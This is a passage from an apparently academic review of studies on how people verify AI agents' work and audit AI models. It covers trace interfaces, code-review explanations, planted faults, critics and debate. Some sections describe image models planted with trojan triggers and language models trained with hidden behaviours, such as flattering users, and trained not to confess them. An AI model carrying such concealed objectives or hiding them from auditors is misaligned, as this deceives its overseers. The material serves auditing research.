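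Participants also disagreed about what counted as a right answer. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and one person wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest price and a third the weekend prices. One person noticed that a recipe was missing but thought five out of six was probably good enough.

This study had no comparison condition, so it could not show whether a different trace would have helped. For the second study, the researchers designed three ways to summarise a trace:

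- Flowchart drew the agent's main actions as connected boxes.
- Citation justified the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots.
- Specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick beside those the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

The agent runs were real, but the researchers wrote the summaries by hand. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, they ticked that requirement anyway. Each participant used all three designs in random order and judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each. A few judgements are missing from the results.

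| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly, of 23 | 9 (39%) | 12 (52%) | 15 (65%) |
| Right answers judged correctly, of 12 | 11 (92%) | 10 (83%) | 12 (100%) |
| Average time per answer | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |
| Average preference rank (1 is best, 4 is worst) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

Specification had the best results, but each design had its own tasks, and the errors in Specification's tasks may have been easier to find. Randomizing the order does not correct for this. Scoring also differed between designs. Participants could answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers accepted this as correct for both of Citation's wrong answers but for only one of the two in each of the other designs. The researchers treated the study as exploratory and used it to choose a design to develop further.

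On average, participants liked the original, unsummarised trace least of the four displays. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them validate an answer, the original trace ranked first.

### Why a reasonable process misled people

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable". People made this mistake most often with Flowchart, the design that displayed the process most prominently.

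An agent can follow a good plan and still carry out one step badly. A box labelled "searched the directory" looks the same whether the agent read the whole directory or stopped at the first page. A sensible plan is therefore weak evidence of a right answer. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and its plan looks sensible in 95% of the runs with right answers and 90% of the runs with wrong ones. Seeing a sensible plan should raise a reviewer's confidence in the answer from 50% to only 51%.

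The process was still useful for finding steps the agent had left out. One task asked for hikes recommended by at least three people with children, and a participant rejected the answer because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. A summary of the process can reveal this kind of omission, but finding a step the agent performed badly requires looking at the evidence for that step.

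The presence of evidence could also be enough to reassure people. Some accepted a wrong answer because there was a screenshot for every criterion they could think of, and some thought they had checked thoroughly when they had missed relevant information. But hiding the process also caused problems. With Specification, people found it hard to see how the pieces fitted together, and they returned to the original trace eight times, compared with four for Flowchart and two for Citation.

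### Faster and more confident, but no more errors caught

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around Specification. The interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to highlighted passages and screenshots in the full trace. The researchers again prepared the annotations by hand from the agent's own account.

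Twelve new participants judged four answers with the new interface and four with the standard trace. Two answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and the tasks paired with them, which corrected the main weakness of the second study. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer. They decided whether each answer was right and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

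The published averages make it possible to work out how many decisions of each kind people made:

| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted, of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Correct decisions, of 48 | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when catching an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
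| Average confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The improvement in accuracy came from people rejecting two fewer right answers. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The effect on accuracy was g = 0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94), so the results are compatible with a moderate loss of accuracy as well as a large gain.

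People who caught an error did so about 41 seconds sooner with the new interface (g = −0.65). The interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero, so even this result is uncertain. The comparison also covers only the errors that people found, which may have differed between interfaces. If the errors found with the new interface took less time to confirm, the average time would fall even if nobody worked faster.

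The largest effect was on confidence when people missed an error (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). With the standard trace, people's confidence averaged 3.64 when they accepted a wrong answer and 5.05 when they accepted a right one. With the new interface, the two averages were almost the same, at 4.82 and 4.71. Low confidence can prompt someone to look again or ask a colleague, so people using the new interface lost a useful warning that they might be wrong.

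This result is based on only 11 missed errors per interface and is one of nine effects that the researchers calculated. Because people missed different numbers of errors, the researchers could not pair each person's results, so they compared the two sets of decisions as if they came from separate groups. This gave up the main advantage of a within-subjects design, and the interval could be too narrow or too wide depending on whether the same people missed errors with both interfaces. It is plausible and worrying that confidence lost its value as a warning of errors, but a larger study is needed to test this.

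The new interface might also help more than these results suggest. Many participants used the web to redo the task themselves, which would help them equally with either interface. Several said they would not bother to do this in everyday life. Participants who started with the new interface may also have learned to look for unstated assumptions before they moved to the standard trace.

### Trust and agreement in AI code review

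The code-review experiment by Gao and colleagues is larger and adds a direct measure of trust. Its 34 participants all had programming experience, and about half were professional developers. Each participant decided whether to accept or reject each of nine proposed changes to an open-source collection of Python programs. GPT-4o had reviewed every change.

Participants saw three changes under each of three conditions. In the verdict-only condition, they saw only the AI's recommendation to accept or reject. In the comments condition, they also saw a list of five to ten reasons. The full condition added highlights in the code, and hovering over one opened a longer explanation of how that passage supported the AI's comment. Participants who never hovered saw little more than they did in the comments condition.

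| | Verdict only | Comments | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Agreed with the AI, of 102 decisions | 68 (66.7%) | 91 (89.2%) | 79 (77.5%) |
| Average time per change | 164 s | 148 s | 166 s |

Participants trusted the AI least with the verdict alone, more with comments and most with full explanations, but they agreed with it most often with comments. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two differences were statistically significant: people trusted the AI more with full explanations than with the verdict alone, and they agreed with it more often with comments than with the verdict alone. The drop in agreement from comments to full explanations had a corrected p-value of .063, so it may be due to chance. The differences in time were not significant.

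Agreement with the AI is desirable only when the AI is right. In this experiment, the AI's recommendation always matched the project's decision on the change, so participants' agreement rate was the same as their accuracy measured against those decisions. By that measure, participants were most accurate with comments. The measure is imperfect because projects sometimes reject sound code for reasons that aren't visible in the code, so a participant who disagreed may occasionally have had a good point.

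Because the AI was never wrong by this standard, the experiment could not measure overreliance. Someone who followed every recommendation without reading any code would have scored 100%. The high trust ratings were also justified, at least for these nine changes.

Gao and colleagues suggest that full explanations gave people more to question. In their typed reasons, only participants in the full condition expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning, which supports this idea. One person found the AI's argument plausible but thought it contradicted the recommendation, and accepted a change the AI had advised rejecting. The researchers think such disagreement may reflect better-informed decisions, but in this experiment every disagreement counted against accuracy. To show that closer scrutiny helps, they would need to include some wrong recommendations, and they propose doing so in future work.

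Full explanations would have to help people catch many more wrong recommendations to make up for the right ones that people reject. Suppose the AI were wrong one time in ten and people agreed with its right recommendations as often as they did in this study. People with full explanations who caught every wrong recommendation would be right 79.7% of the time, while people with comments who caught none would be right 80.3% of the time. Full explanations could be the better choice only if the AI were wrong more often, or if accepting a bad change did much more harm than rejecting a good one, as is often the case in code review.

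A flaw in the software that shuffled the tasks also upset the experiment's counterbalancing, making some pairings of tasks and conditions more common than others. Each condition still had one easy, one medium and one hard change, but if changes on which people tended to disagree with the AI appeared more often with the verdict alone, agreement would look lower in that condition even if the condition itself had no effect. Comparing each person's decisions across conditions cannot correct for this, because the imbalance is in the tasks. No one reviewed code without AI advice, so the results cannot show whether the AI improved people's decisions. A comparison with unaided review would be useful because some companies already run AI reviewers on every proposed change.

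### When every outcome is a rating

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a harder reviewing task in *Atlas*. Their tool is for researchers who leave an agent to work on a question and come back to a large number of papers, hypotheses and experiments. Atlas shows the run as a tree, with branches for the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and can arrange the results as a table, timeline, graph or other display.

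Fourteen researchers each submitted two questions from their own work. An agent spent an average of 84 minutes on each question and produced about 170 items. Participants then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace with a chat window and a file viewer, with 20 minutes per run. Half started with Atlas. The standard workspace contained the same kind of record, including directions the agent had ruled out, so the study compared how the tools organised information rather than how much they provided.

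Participants strongly favoured Atlas over the standard workspace. They rated how well they could see what the agent had decided and why on a seven-point scale, with a median of 6.0 for Atlas and 3.8 for the standard workspace. For making sense of the results, the medians were 6.0 and 4.0. Median workload, on a scale of 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the standard workspace, and 13 of the 14 participants reported a lower workload with Atlas.

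None of these outcomes is objective, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not establish whether people verify an agent's work more accurately with Atlas. Participants could also easily see how the versions differed, because Atlas was the standard workspace with extra features, and some survey statements closely matched those features. One was "I could tell which directions the agent considered but did not pursue", which is what the branches display. A high rating shows that people noticed the branches and believed they understood them, but they may have misread the agent's decisions. The tree also depends on the agent's record of its own choices, so it could be clear but misleading if that record is inaccurate.

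The runs people reviewed in the standard workspace contained 190 items on average, compared with 151 in Atlas. This gap could easily have arisen by chance, and most of it came from the number of papers, but having less to review may have contributed to the lower workload in Atlas. Suh and colleagues found no sign that the order of the interfaces affected the ratings, but with only seven people starting on each, they could have detected only a very large effect.

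One task asked participants to mark the points where the agent had changed direction or ruled something out. The record contained about six ruled-out directions per run. The researchers could have compared participants' marks with the record to get an objective measure of how many of the ruled-out directions participants found with each interface.

The best evidence that Atlas can expose an error comes from a follow-up in which six participants used it for about a week. One of them had understood from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then learned from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. This is a single case without a comparison, but a review tool should help people find this kind of error.

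### How the choice of outcome changes the conclusion

If each team had measured only one kind of outcome, it would have reached a different conclusion:

| | Ratings only | Speed only | Accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | The new interface is better because people are more confident | The new interface may help people find errors sooner | No clear difference, and people catch the same number of errors |
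| Gao and colleagues | Full explanations are best | No clear difference | Comments are best when the AI is always right |
| Suh and colleagues | Atlas is much better | Not measured | Not measured |

The ratings favoured the most elaborate display in all three studies. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people rated their confidence in their own decisions, which is different from trust in the agent, but a developer who looked only at that rating would still have chosen the new interface. In the two studies that measured accuracy, the accuracy results gave the elaborate displays less support than the ratings did.

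A company that judged code review explanations only by review time might have dropped them, since people took about as long without them. It would then have lost the much higher accuracy that people achieved with comments. In the Atlas study, participants felt less time pressure with the new tool, but this does not show that they could have finished sooner, because both sessions had the same time limit.

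Accuracy is the most useful of these measures for a reviewer's main job, but it would not have shown the most worrying result in the browser-agent study. People caught 13 of 24 errors with either interface, but those who missed errors with the new one were more confident in their mistakes, so they may have been less likely to ask anyone else to check.

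## Planted-error tests of tools for investigating AI models

In the studies of agent traces and code review, people judged single pieces of work. Other tools help people investigate the AI system itself and look for faults that could affect its work in many cases. These tools are hard to test on an ordinary model because nobody knows all its faults. If investigators find nothing, the tool may have failed or the model may be sound, and their trust ratings would not show which.

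Researchers can test a tool by putting a known fault into a model, giving people the tool and counting how many find the fault. Dodge (2022), in *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI*, hypothesizes that if researchers can closely control some property of an AI system, they can judge an explanation by whether it exposes a change they have made. Researchers can also plant faults in single outputs, such as code that an agent has written.

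These tests usually measure *recall*, the share of the known faults that people find. Some also measure *precision*, the share of people's reports that identify a known fault. Someone who reported everything as a fault would have perfect recall but poor precision.

### After-Action Review for AI

The US Army devised the after-action review, a structured team discussion of what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen and why. Researchers at Oregon State University adapted it into After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), a seven-step procedure for assessing an AI agent. A facilitator first explains the rules and the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen, and the assessor describes what the agent did, why it did so and what can be learned from it. At the end, the assessor draws lessons from all the decisions together.

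*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the procedure helps people find faults in an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Two AI players buy buildings that produce troops, which try to destroy the other side's bases. The agent chooses its purchases by predicting what would follow from each option. Its explanation shows part of this search as a tree of predicted moves and game states, with the estimated chance of winning for each branch.

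The 65 participants had all played strategy games for at least ten hours, and none had taken a class in AI. The researchers flipped a coin to assign 33 of them to the group with the procedure and 32 to the group without it. Both groups watched the same game and had the same explanations. The researchers told everyone that the agent would lose and that their main task was to find problems in its actions.

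The game paused at two points, and participants spent 10 to 40 minutes searching the tree at each pause. Those using the procedure had to finish one row of the tree before starting another. For each problem, they answered questions about what was happening, why, and what they would change, and they could also label it. The other group could move around the tree freely and wrote a single description of each problem.

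Khanna and colleagues defined a fault as an error in the agent's reasoning, not a bad move. The tree contained ten faults, of which five were wrong predictions about the next state of the game and five were wrong estimates of who would win. The researchers started from errors the agent had really made, which they found by searching for predictions that broke the game's rules, such as a damaged base regaining health. In pilot sessions people rarely found the subtler ones, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten. In one case, the agent had four buildings producing marines, so there could be at most four marines, but the researchers edited the prediction to show 21.

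Participants could earn one point for locating a fault and one for describing it, or half a point for a partly correct description. Recall is the share of the 20 available points that a participant earned.

| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Average number of problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Average recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Average precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

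People using the procedure scored the equivalent of about 2.3 complete faults each, compared with 0.8 in the other group. The difference in recall was large (1.12 standard deviations) and very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in precision was barely significant (p = .046). For each of the ten faults, more people found it in the procedure group than in the other group.

The procedure group reported twice as many problems as the other group, or about seven more per person. With these extra reports, each participant identified the equivalent of about 1.5 more faults, or 22 per 100 reports, which is better than the other group's overall rate. The procedure group's higher recall was therefore not just a result of clicking on more things. Measured precision may be too low for both groups, because participants got no credit for finding a genuine fault that was not among the ten.

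The paper's summary says that people using the procedure were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault. That figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference if readers take it as a ratio of probabilities. For example, if 10% of one group find a fault, the odds are 1 to 9. Six times those odds is 6 to 9, a probability of 40%, which is four times as likely. Recall, the share of faults found, was nearly three times as high in the procedure group as in the other group.

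The coin flip makes it likely that the procedure caused the improvement, but its structure may not be the reason. People using it spent significantly more time on the task, which may have helped. They also wrote more about each problem, which gave the scorers more text in which to find a correct description. A control group that answered the same number of questions in any order would help separate these effects.

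People who more often used labels that referred to game concepts, arithmetic or how the AI worked tended to score higher (correlations of 0.46 to 0.54). Labelling may have helped them see patterns, or better investigators may have written better labels. Even with the procedure, people missed more than three-quarters of the available points. Khanna and colleagues think the two-hour sessions were too short.

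### Agents altered by a known amount

A list of faults gives researchers only rough control over how hard the test is. Dodge's dissertation presents another method, *mutant agent generation*, in which researchers make several altered versions of one agent and ask people to rank them by quality. *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) used this method with agents that played a four-in-a-row board game.

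The agent is a neural network that scores each possible move by estimating its likely outcomes. Participants could step through games and view the scores as they changed over time, laid out on the board, or sorted from best to worst. In the dissertation, Dodge examined several ways of producing agents of different quality, including saving copies of the network at different stages of training, training it too narrowly against particular opponents, corrupting its perception or actions, and adding random noise to chosen layers.

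The advantage of this method is that researchers can make the agents as similar as they like. Dodge points out that people may be able to tell an expert from a beginner after watching them once, but may need an explanation to separate two experts. If the agents are even more alike, people may be unable to rank them whatever explanation they get. Dodge and colleagues therefore propose measuring an explanation's *resolution*, by analogy with the finest detail an instrument can detect.

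Ranking also allows partial credit. Four agents form six pairs, and guessing puts three of them in the right order on average. If people get five pairs right with one explanation and four with another, researchers can measure the difference even if nobody gets the whole order right.

But the result may depend on how the researchers altered the agents. Random noise could cause strange blunders that a properly trained agent would never make, so people might notice the strangeness without being able to judge skill. A copy saved early in training has more natural weaknesses, but researchers have less control over them. An explanation that helps people rank both kinds of agent would be a safer choice than one tested on noise alone.

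An earlier study of AAR/AI in the dissertation suggests that seeing an agent's predictions helps people find faults. It analysed written answers from 22 participants who watched the StarCraft agent. Some saw only the agent's candidate moves and the estimated value of each, while others also saw its predictions of what would happen next. People who saw the predictions made nine comments that identified a flaw or called the explanation confusing, compared with four from the others.

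People who saw only the values mostly objected to the agent's strategy, such as its failure to spend all its resources, while one person who saw the predictions noticed that the agent had expected marines that never appeared. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can verify them, since people can check a prediction against the next round of the game. The study had no list of known faults to score these comments against, so it could not measure how many faults people missed.

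### Hidden triggers in image models

Some earlier planted-error tests used image classifiers. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 *trojans* in a network that sorts photos into 1,000 categories. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a model give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain trigger is present. The researchers planted them by altering a small fraction of the training images or their labels.

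The twelve trojans used three types of trigger, with four trojans for each type. A small patch, such as a smiley emoji, could make the model classify any photo as a bullfrog. A visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin, could make it answer "ice cream". An ordinary object in the photo, such as a fork, could make it answer "cicada".

The researchers tested nine *feature synthesis* tools, which construct images that push a model towards a chosen answer. If a smiley face makes the model answer "bullfrog", a good tool's images for "bullfrog" should contain something that looks like a smiley face. For each trojan, participants saw a tool's ten best images and picked the trigger from eight options. Ten separate groups of 100 people took part. Nine groups each saw images from a different tool, and the tenth saw images from all nine.

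Random guessing would give 12.5% correct answers. People did clearly better with the best tools, but no tool brought the average above 50%. If people who did not recognise the trigger guessed at random, a score of 50% would mean that about 43% had recognised it. No tool worked well for the style triggers. The group that saw all the tools' images did best overall, but its lead over the best single tool was not statistically significant.

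Even these modest scores came from a much easier task than a real investigation. The correct trigger was always among the eight options. The researchers also knew which wrong category each trojan made the model choose, so they could point the tools at that category out of 1,000. A real investigator would have to find the suspicious category first and then describe the trigger without a list. Casper and colleagues add that planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than real debugging.

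With 100 people per group, a tool's score on one trojan has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so two tools must differ by about 14 points before the difference is unlikely to be chance. As with the scenarios in the approval-screen study, more participants would not make up for the small number of trojans, because a tool that happened to suit forks and sandwiches might do worse with other objects.

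### What happens when nobody warns the investigators

Participants in a planted-error test usually know that there is something to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) varied whether participants knew this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They studied false cues, which are features that go with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. For example, a model might learn to estimate the age of a child's bones from a hospital's tag on the X-ray.

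The researchers trained some image models to depend on a false cue. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to a picture changed the model's answer to the category linked to that cue more than 85% of the time. Two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, judged models that identified dog breeds. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible false cues, and asked them all how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

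Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The first was a heatmap of the most influential parts of the picture. The second showed how strongly the model's answers depended on concepts such as a striped pattern. The third showed the training images that had most influenced the answer.

| Median recommendation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
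|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People clearly rejected the faulty model only when they had been warned and saw concepts as the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these tools can confirm a suspicion about a visible cue but are ineffective when the user does not know what to look for. The concept tool, for example, tests only the concepts its user chooses, and someone who has never thought about hospital tags has no reason to test for them.

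Even without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concepts gave the sound model a median rating of 4 and the faulty one 3, so the explanations may have led some of them to doubt the faulty model. But medians on a five-point scale are a crude measure. People who were warned but saw only predictions gave the faulty model a higher median rating than the sound one, which is hard to explain except by chance or by the faulty model's predictions looking convincing.

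The warning also lowered the sound model's median from 4 to 3 in two of the four conditions. So some of the apparent success at catching the faulty model with concepts may have come from general suspicion, as with the approval screens. Researchers can detect this only if they include sound models in the test.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown false cues. It proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on this ability. But the score rates the information in an explanation and does not establish whether a person would notice the false cue, which Adebayo and colleagues measured in their experiment.

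### Hidden behaviour in language models

In a 2025 auditing exercise by Marks and colleagues, teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. Exercises like this are closer to real investigations than multiple-choice surveys are, because teams have to come up with their own hypotheses. They also produce far fewer results, because teammates share what they find, so each team counts as one observation.

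Suppose five teams have a tool and five do not, and four teams succeed with the tool but only one succeeds without it. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in five. An exercise this small could not reliably measure how much the tool helps, though the teams' notes could be valuable for showing how it led to a discovery. If every team investigates the same model, the result also depends on one hidden objective and on how the researchers planted it.

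Having many models helps with that last problem. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. An AI agent, rather than a person, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it questioned the model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right.

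With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. These figures don't show how well people would do with the same tools, since a person might use a tool more cleverly than the agent or give up long before reading all its output. *AuditBench* also gives full marks to an investigator who makes one right guess and nine wrong ones.

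The planting method made a large difference to the results. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the hidden behaviour and others on documents that described it. They also trained every model not to confess, since the models often admitted their behaviour when asked. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but helped much less on those trained on demonstrations. With the milder training against confession, tools that look inside the model raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on the others.

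A tool can therefore do well by picking up traces of how the researchers planted a fault. Earlier research that Sheshadri and colleagues cite found that simple techniques could recover the training material of some models trained on documents. A model whose misbehavior arose naturally might not contain such traces, so a human study that used only one planting method could make a tool look far more useful than it is.

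Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that produced accurate evidence did not always help the agent. Sometimes the agent used a tool too little, could not separate useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. People could fail in the same ways, but it would take a study of people to find out. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents another automated method, which reveals hidden behaviour by briefly retraining the model on a small, fixed set of examples. The method worked in controlled settings, but this does not show how a human investigator would interpret its results.

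### Whether practice at finding faults improves reliance

Searching for faults might also teach people when to doubt an AI system, because they see it go wrong. *To Err Is AI!*, a 2024 study by He, Bharos and Gadiraju at Delft University of Technology, tested this with the task Schemmer and colleagues had used, deciding whether hotel reviews are genuine or fake.

The analysis included 234 online workers, who judged ten reviews, did eight more in a middle stage, and then judged another ten. For each review, they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, with the words that had most influenced it highlighted. The AI was right on eight reviews in each set of ten. In the middle stage, 57 people continued with the same task. The other 177 practised debugging by correcting the highlighting and saying whether the advice was right, and then learned what they had missed. The researchers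 divided these 177 into three groups, which saw the AI perform well and badly in different orders.

He and colleagues expected debugging to help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Instead, people who had practised did slightly worse afterwards:

| People who practised debugging | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
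| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

The fall in accuracy was statistically significant within these groups. But the change in accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups, one of which had not practised debugging. Tiredness or a slightly harder second set of reviews could have lowered accuracy in every group. The study therefore found no sign that the practice helped, but did not establish that it did harm.

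The figures after practice imply that people followed right advice 30% of the time and wrong advice 39% of the time, so they had not learned to tell the two apart. The 39% figure is uncertain because each person saw only two wrong recommendations in each set of ten. Before the practice, people also underestimated the AI. They thought it was right on about six reviews in ten, when it was right on eight, so learning about its weaknesses may not have been what they needed most.

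The practice may have reinforced this mistake, because the AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of the others. Researchers have good reason to include many errors, since people learn little about faults from cases without any, but participants may reasonably conclude that the AI is worse than it is. Reliance fell most in the group that saw the AI's worst performances first, whose switching rate dropped from 39% to 29%, although the differences between the orders were not significant.

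As with the approval screens, a test in which faults are common also understates the share of reports that would be false alarms in practice. Suppose investigators using a tool report a fault in 60% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. If half the models are faulty, 86% of the reports will be correct, but if only one in a hundred is faulty, about 6% will be. *AuditBench* cannot reveal this problem because all 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour. A human study of it would need many more sound models than faulty ones, and investigators who did not know how many faults to expect.

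## Experiments with AI critics and debaters that assist human judges

A critic is an AI system that lists the flaws in another system's answer. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which is right. Both give a reviewer reasons to doubt an answer, which an agent's report on its own work rarely does.

Most of the experiments come from research on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so training may reward wrong answers that people mistake for correct ones. To test a remedy, researchers need judges who know less than the AI, so they limit the judges' time, pick a subject the judges don't know or hide a document that the AI can read. They use questions with known answers so that they can tell whether the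 judges are right.

### Finding flaws in summaries

In an early experiment at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked paid labellers to write as many criticisms as they could of a summary covering one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Some labellers worked alone, while others also saw up to eight criticisms from a language model, which they could adopt or edit. All of them had access to the text but were told to read only as much of it as they needed.

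The summaries came from the model, from a person doing the task honestly, or from a person who had deliberately included a hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers with the critic found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and rated them 4.9 out of 7 on average instead of 5.6.

Labellers might have written more criticisms with the critic only because they accepted false ones. To check this, the researchers asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries whether labellers had found the intended flaw. Labellers found it 45% of the time with the critic and 27% without. The summary writers judged 71% of the criticisms made with the critic valid, and 73% of those made without it, so the quality was about the same.

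But when people write more criticisms of the same quality, they also write more bad ones. Labellers made 0.96 valid criticisms per misleading summary with help and 0.62 without. The shares that were valid imply that they also made about 0.39 invalid criticisms with help and 0.23 without.

The experiment also can't show whether the lower ratings were more accurate, because there was no correct rating to compare them with. Saunders and colleagues had first asked people to compare answers, which is closer to a real decision, but found that task harder to work with. They chose flaw-finding partly because they expected it to show the effect of assistance most easily.

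### Real bugs and invented ones

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained this version of GPT-4 to write critiques that contractors would rate highly. The researchers trained it mostly on code written by ChatGPT into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. They tested it on more of this kind of code and on code where an earlier reviewer had noticed a naturally occurring bug.

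The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. In another condition, reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. On code with natural bugs, these assisted critiques were more comprehensive than those written by people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. The assisted critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than the critiques written by people working alone.

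A critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention a real bug and also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance. Their software generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest score:

score = predicted quality + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also contain more false claims. The researchers do not know which bonus size would help reviewers most.

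How readily a critic should flag programs depends on what reviewers do with the flags. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are faulty. A cautious critic flags 10 of the faulty programs and 8 of the sound ones, while a thorough critic flags 16 faulty and 40 sound. A reviewer who checks every flag correctly will catch 16 faulty programs with the thorough critic and 10 with the cautious one. But a reviewer who believes every flag will wrongly reject 40 sound programs with the thorough critic, instead of 8. A reviewer who has time for only 18 checks, and chooses flags at random, will catch about 5 faulty programs with the thorough critic and all 10 with the cautious one.

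CriticGPT's evaluation could not measure decisions to accept or reject code, because contractors rated the critiques instead. Every program in the two main tests also had a known bug, so there was no sound code for people to reject wrongly. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal test would compare models trained on ratings from people who had the critic with models trained on ratings from people who did not, but that it was too expensive.

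One experiment came closer to measuring the critic's effect on decisions. Researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second reviewers rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The gap overstates the effect of reading a critique, because the first group included only answers that the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed in problems that the critic had invented.

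### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Debate is based on the idea that lying should be harder than exposing a lie. If one debater makes a false claim, the other has a reason to point it out, and the judge only has to decide which argument is sound.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether debate helps a judge find the right answer, using human debaters, most from New York University's debate team. Each question was about a science fiction story and had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine.

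The comparison condition was *consultancy*, in which a single adviser, who also had the story, argued for one answer and the judge could ask questions. The researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The study had no condition without help, but most judges started close to 50% confidence because they had not read the story and had little basis for guessing.

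The comparison was not well controlled, because the researchers ran debates for months before introducing consultancy, and different people took part at different times. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate no longer had an advantage, and judges were right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

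Judges also stated how likely each answer was, and earned a score for it:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

A judge who answered 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. Judges in those three conditions were right at least 74% of the time, yet they would have scored better on average by answering 50% immediately, because confident mistakes were heavily penalized and each extra round lowered their score.

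Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stories from the same collection but got better results from AI debaters. For each argument, the software generated 16 versions and kept the one another model rated most persuasive. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Accuracy rose to 78% with a single AI adviser, which again argued for the wrong answer half the time, and to 88% with a debate. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference.

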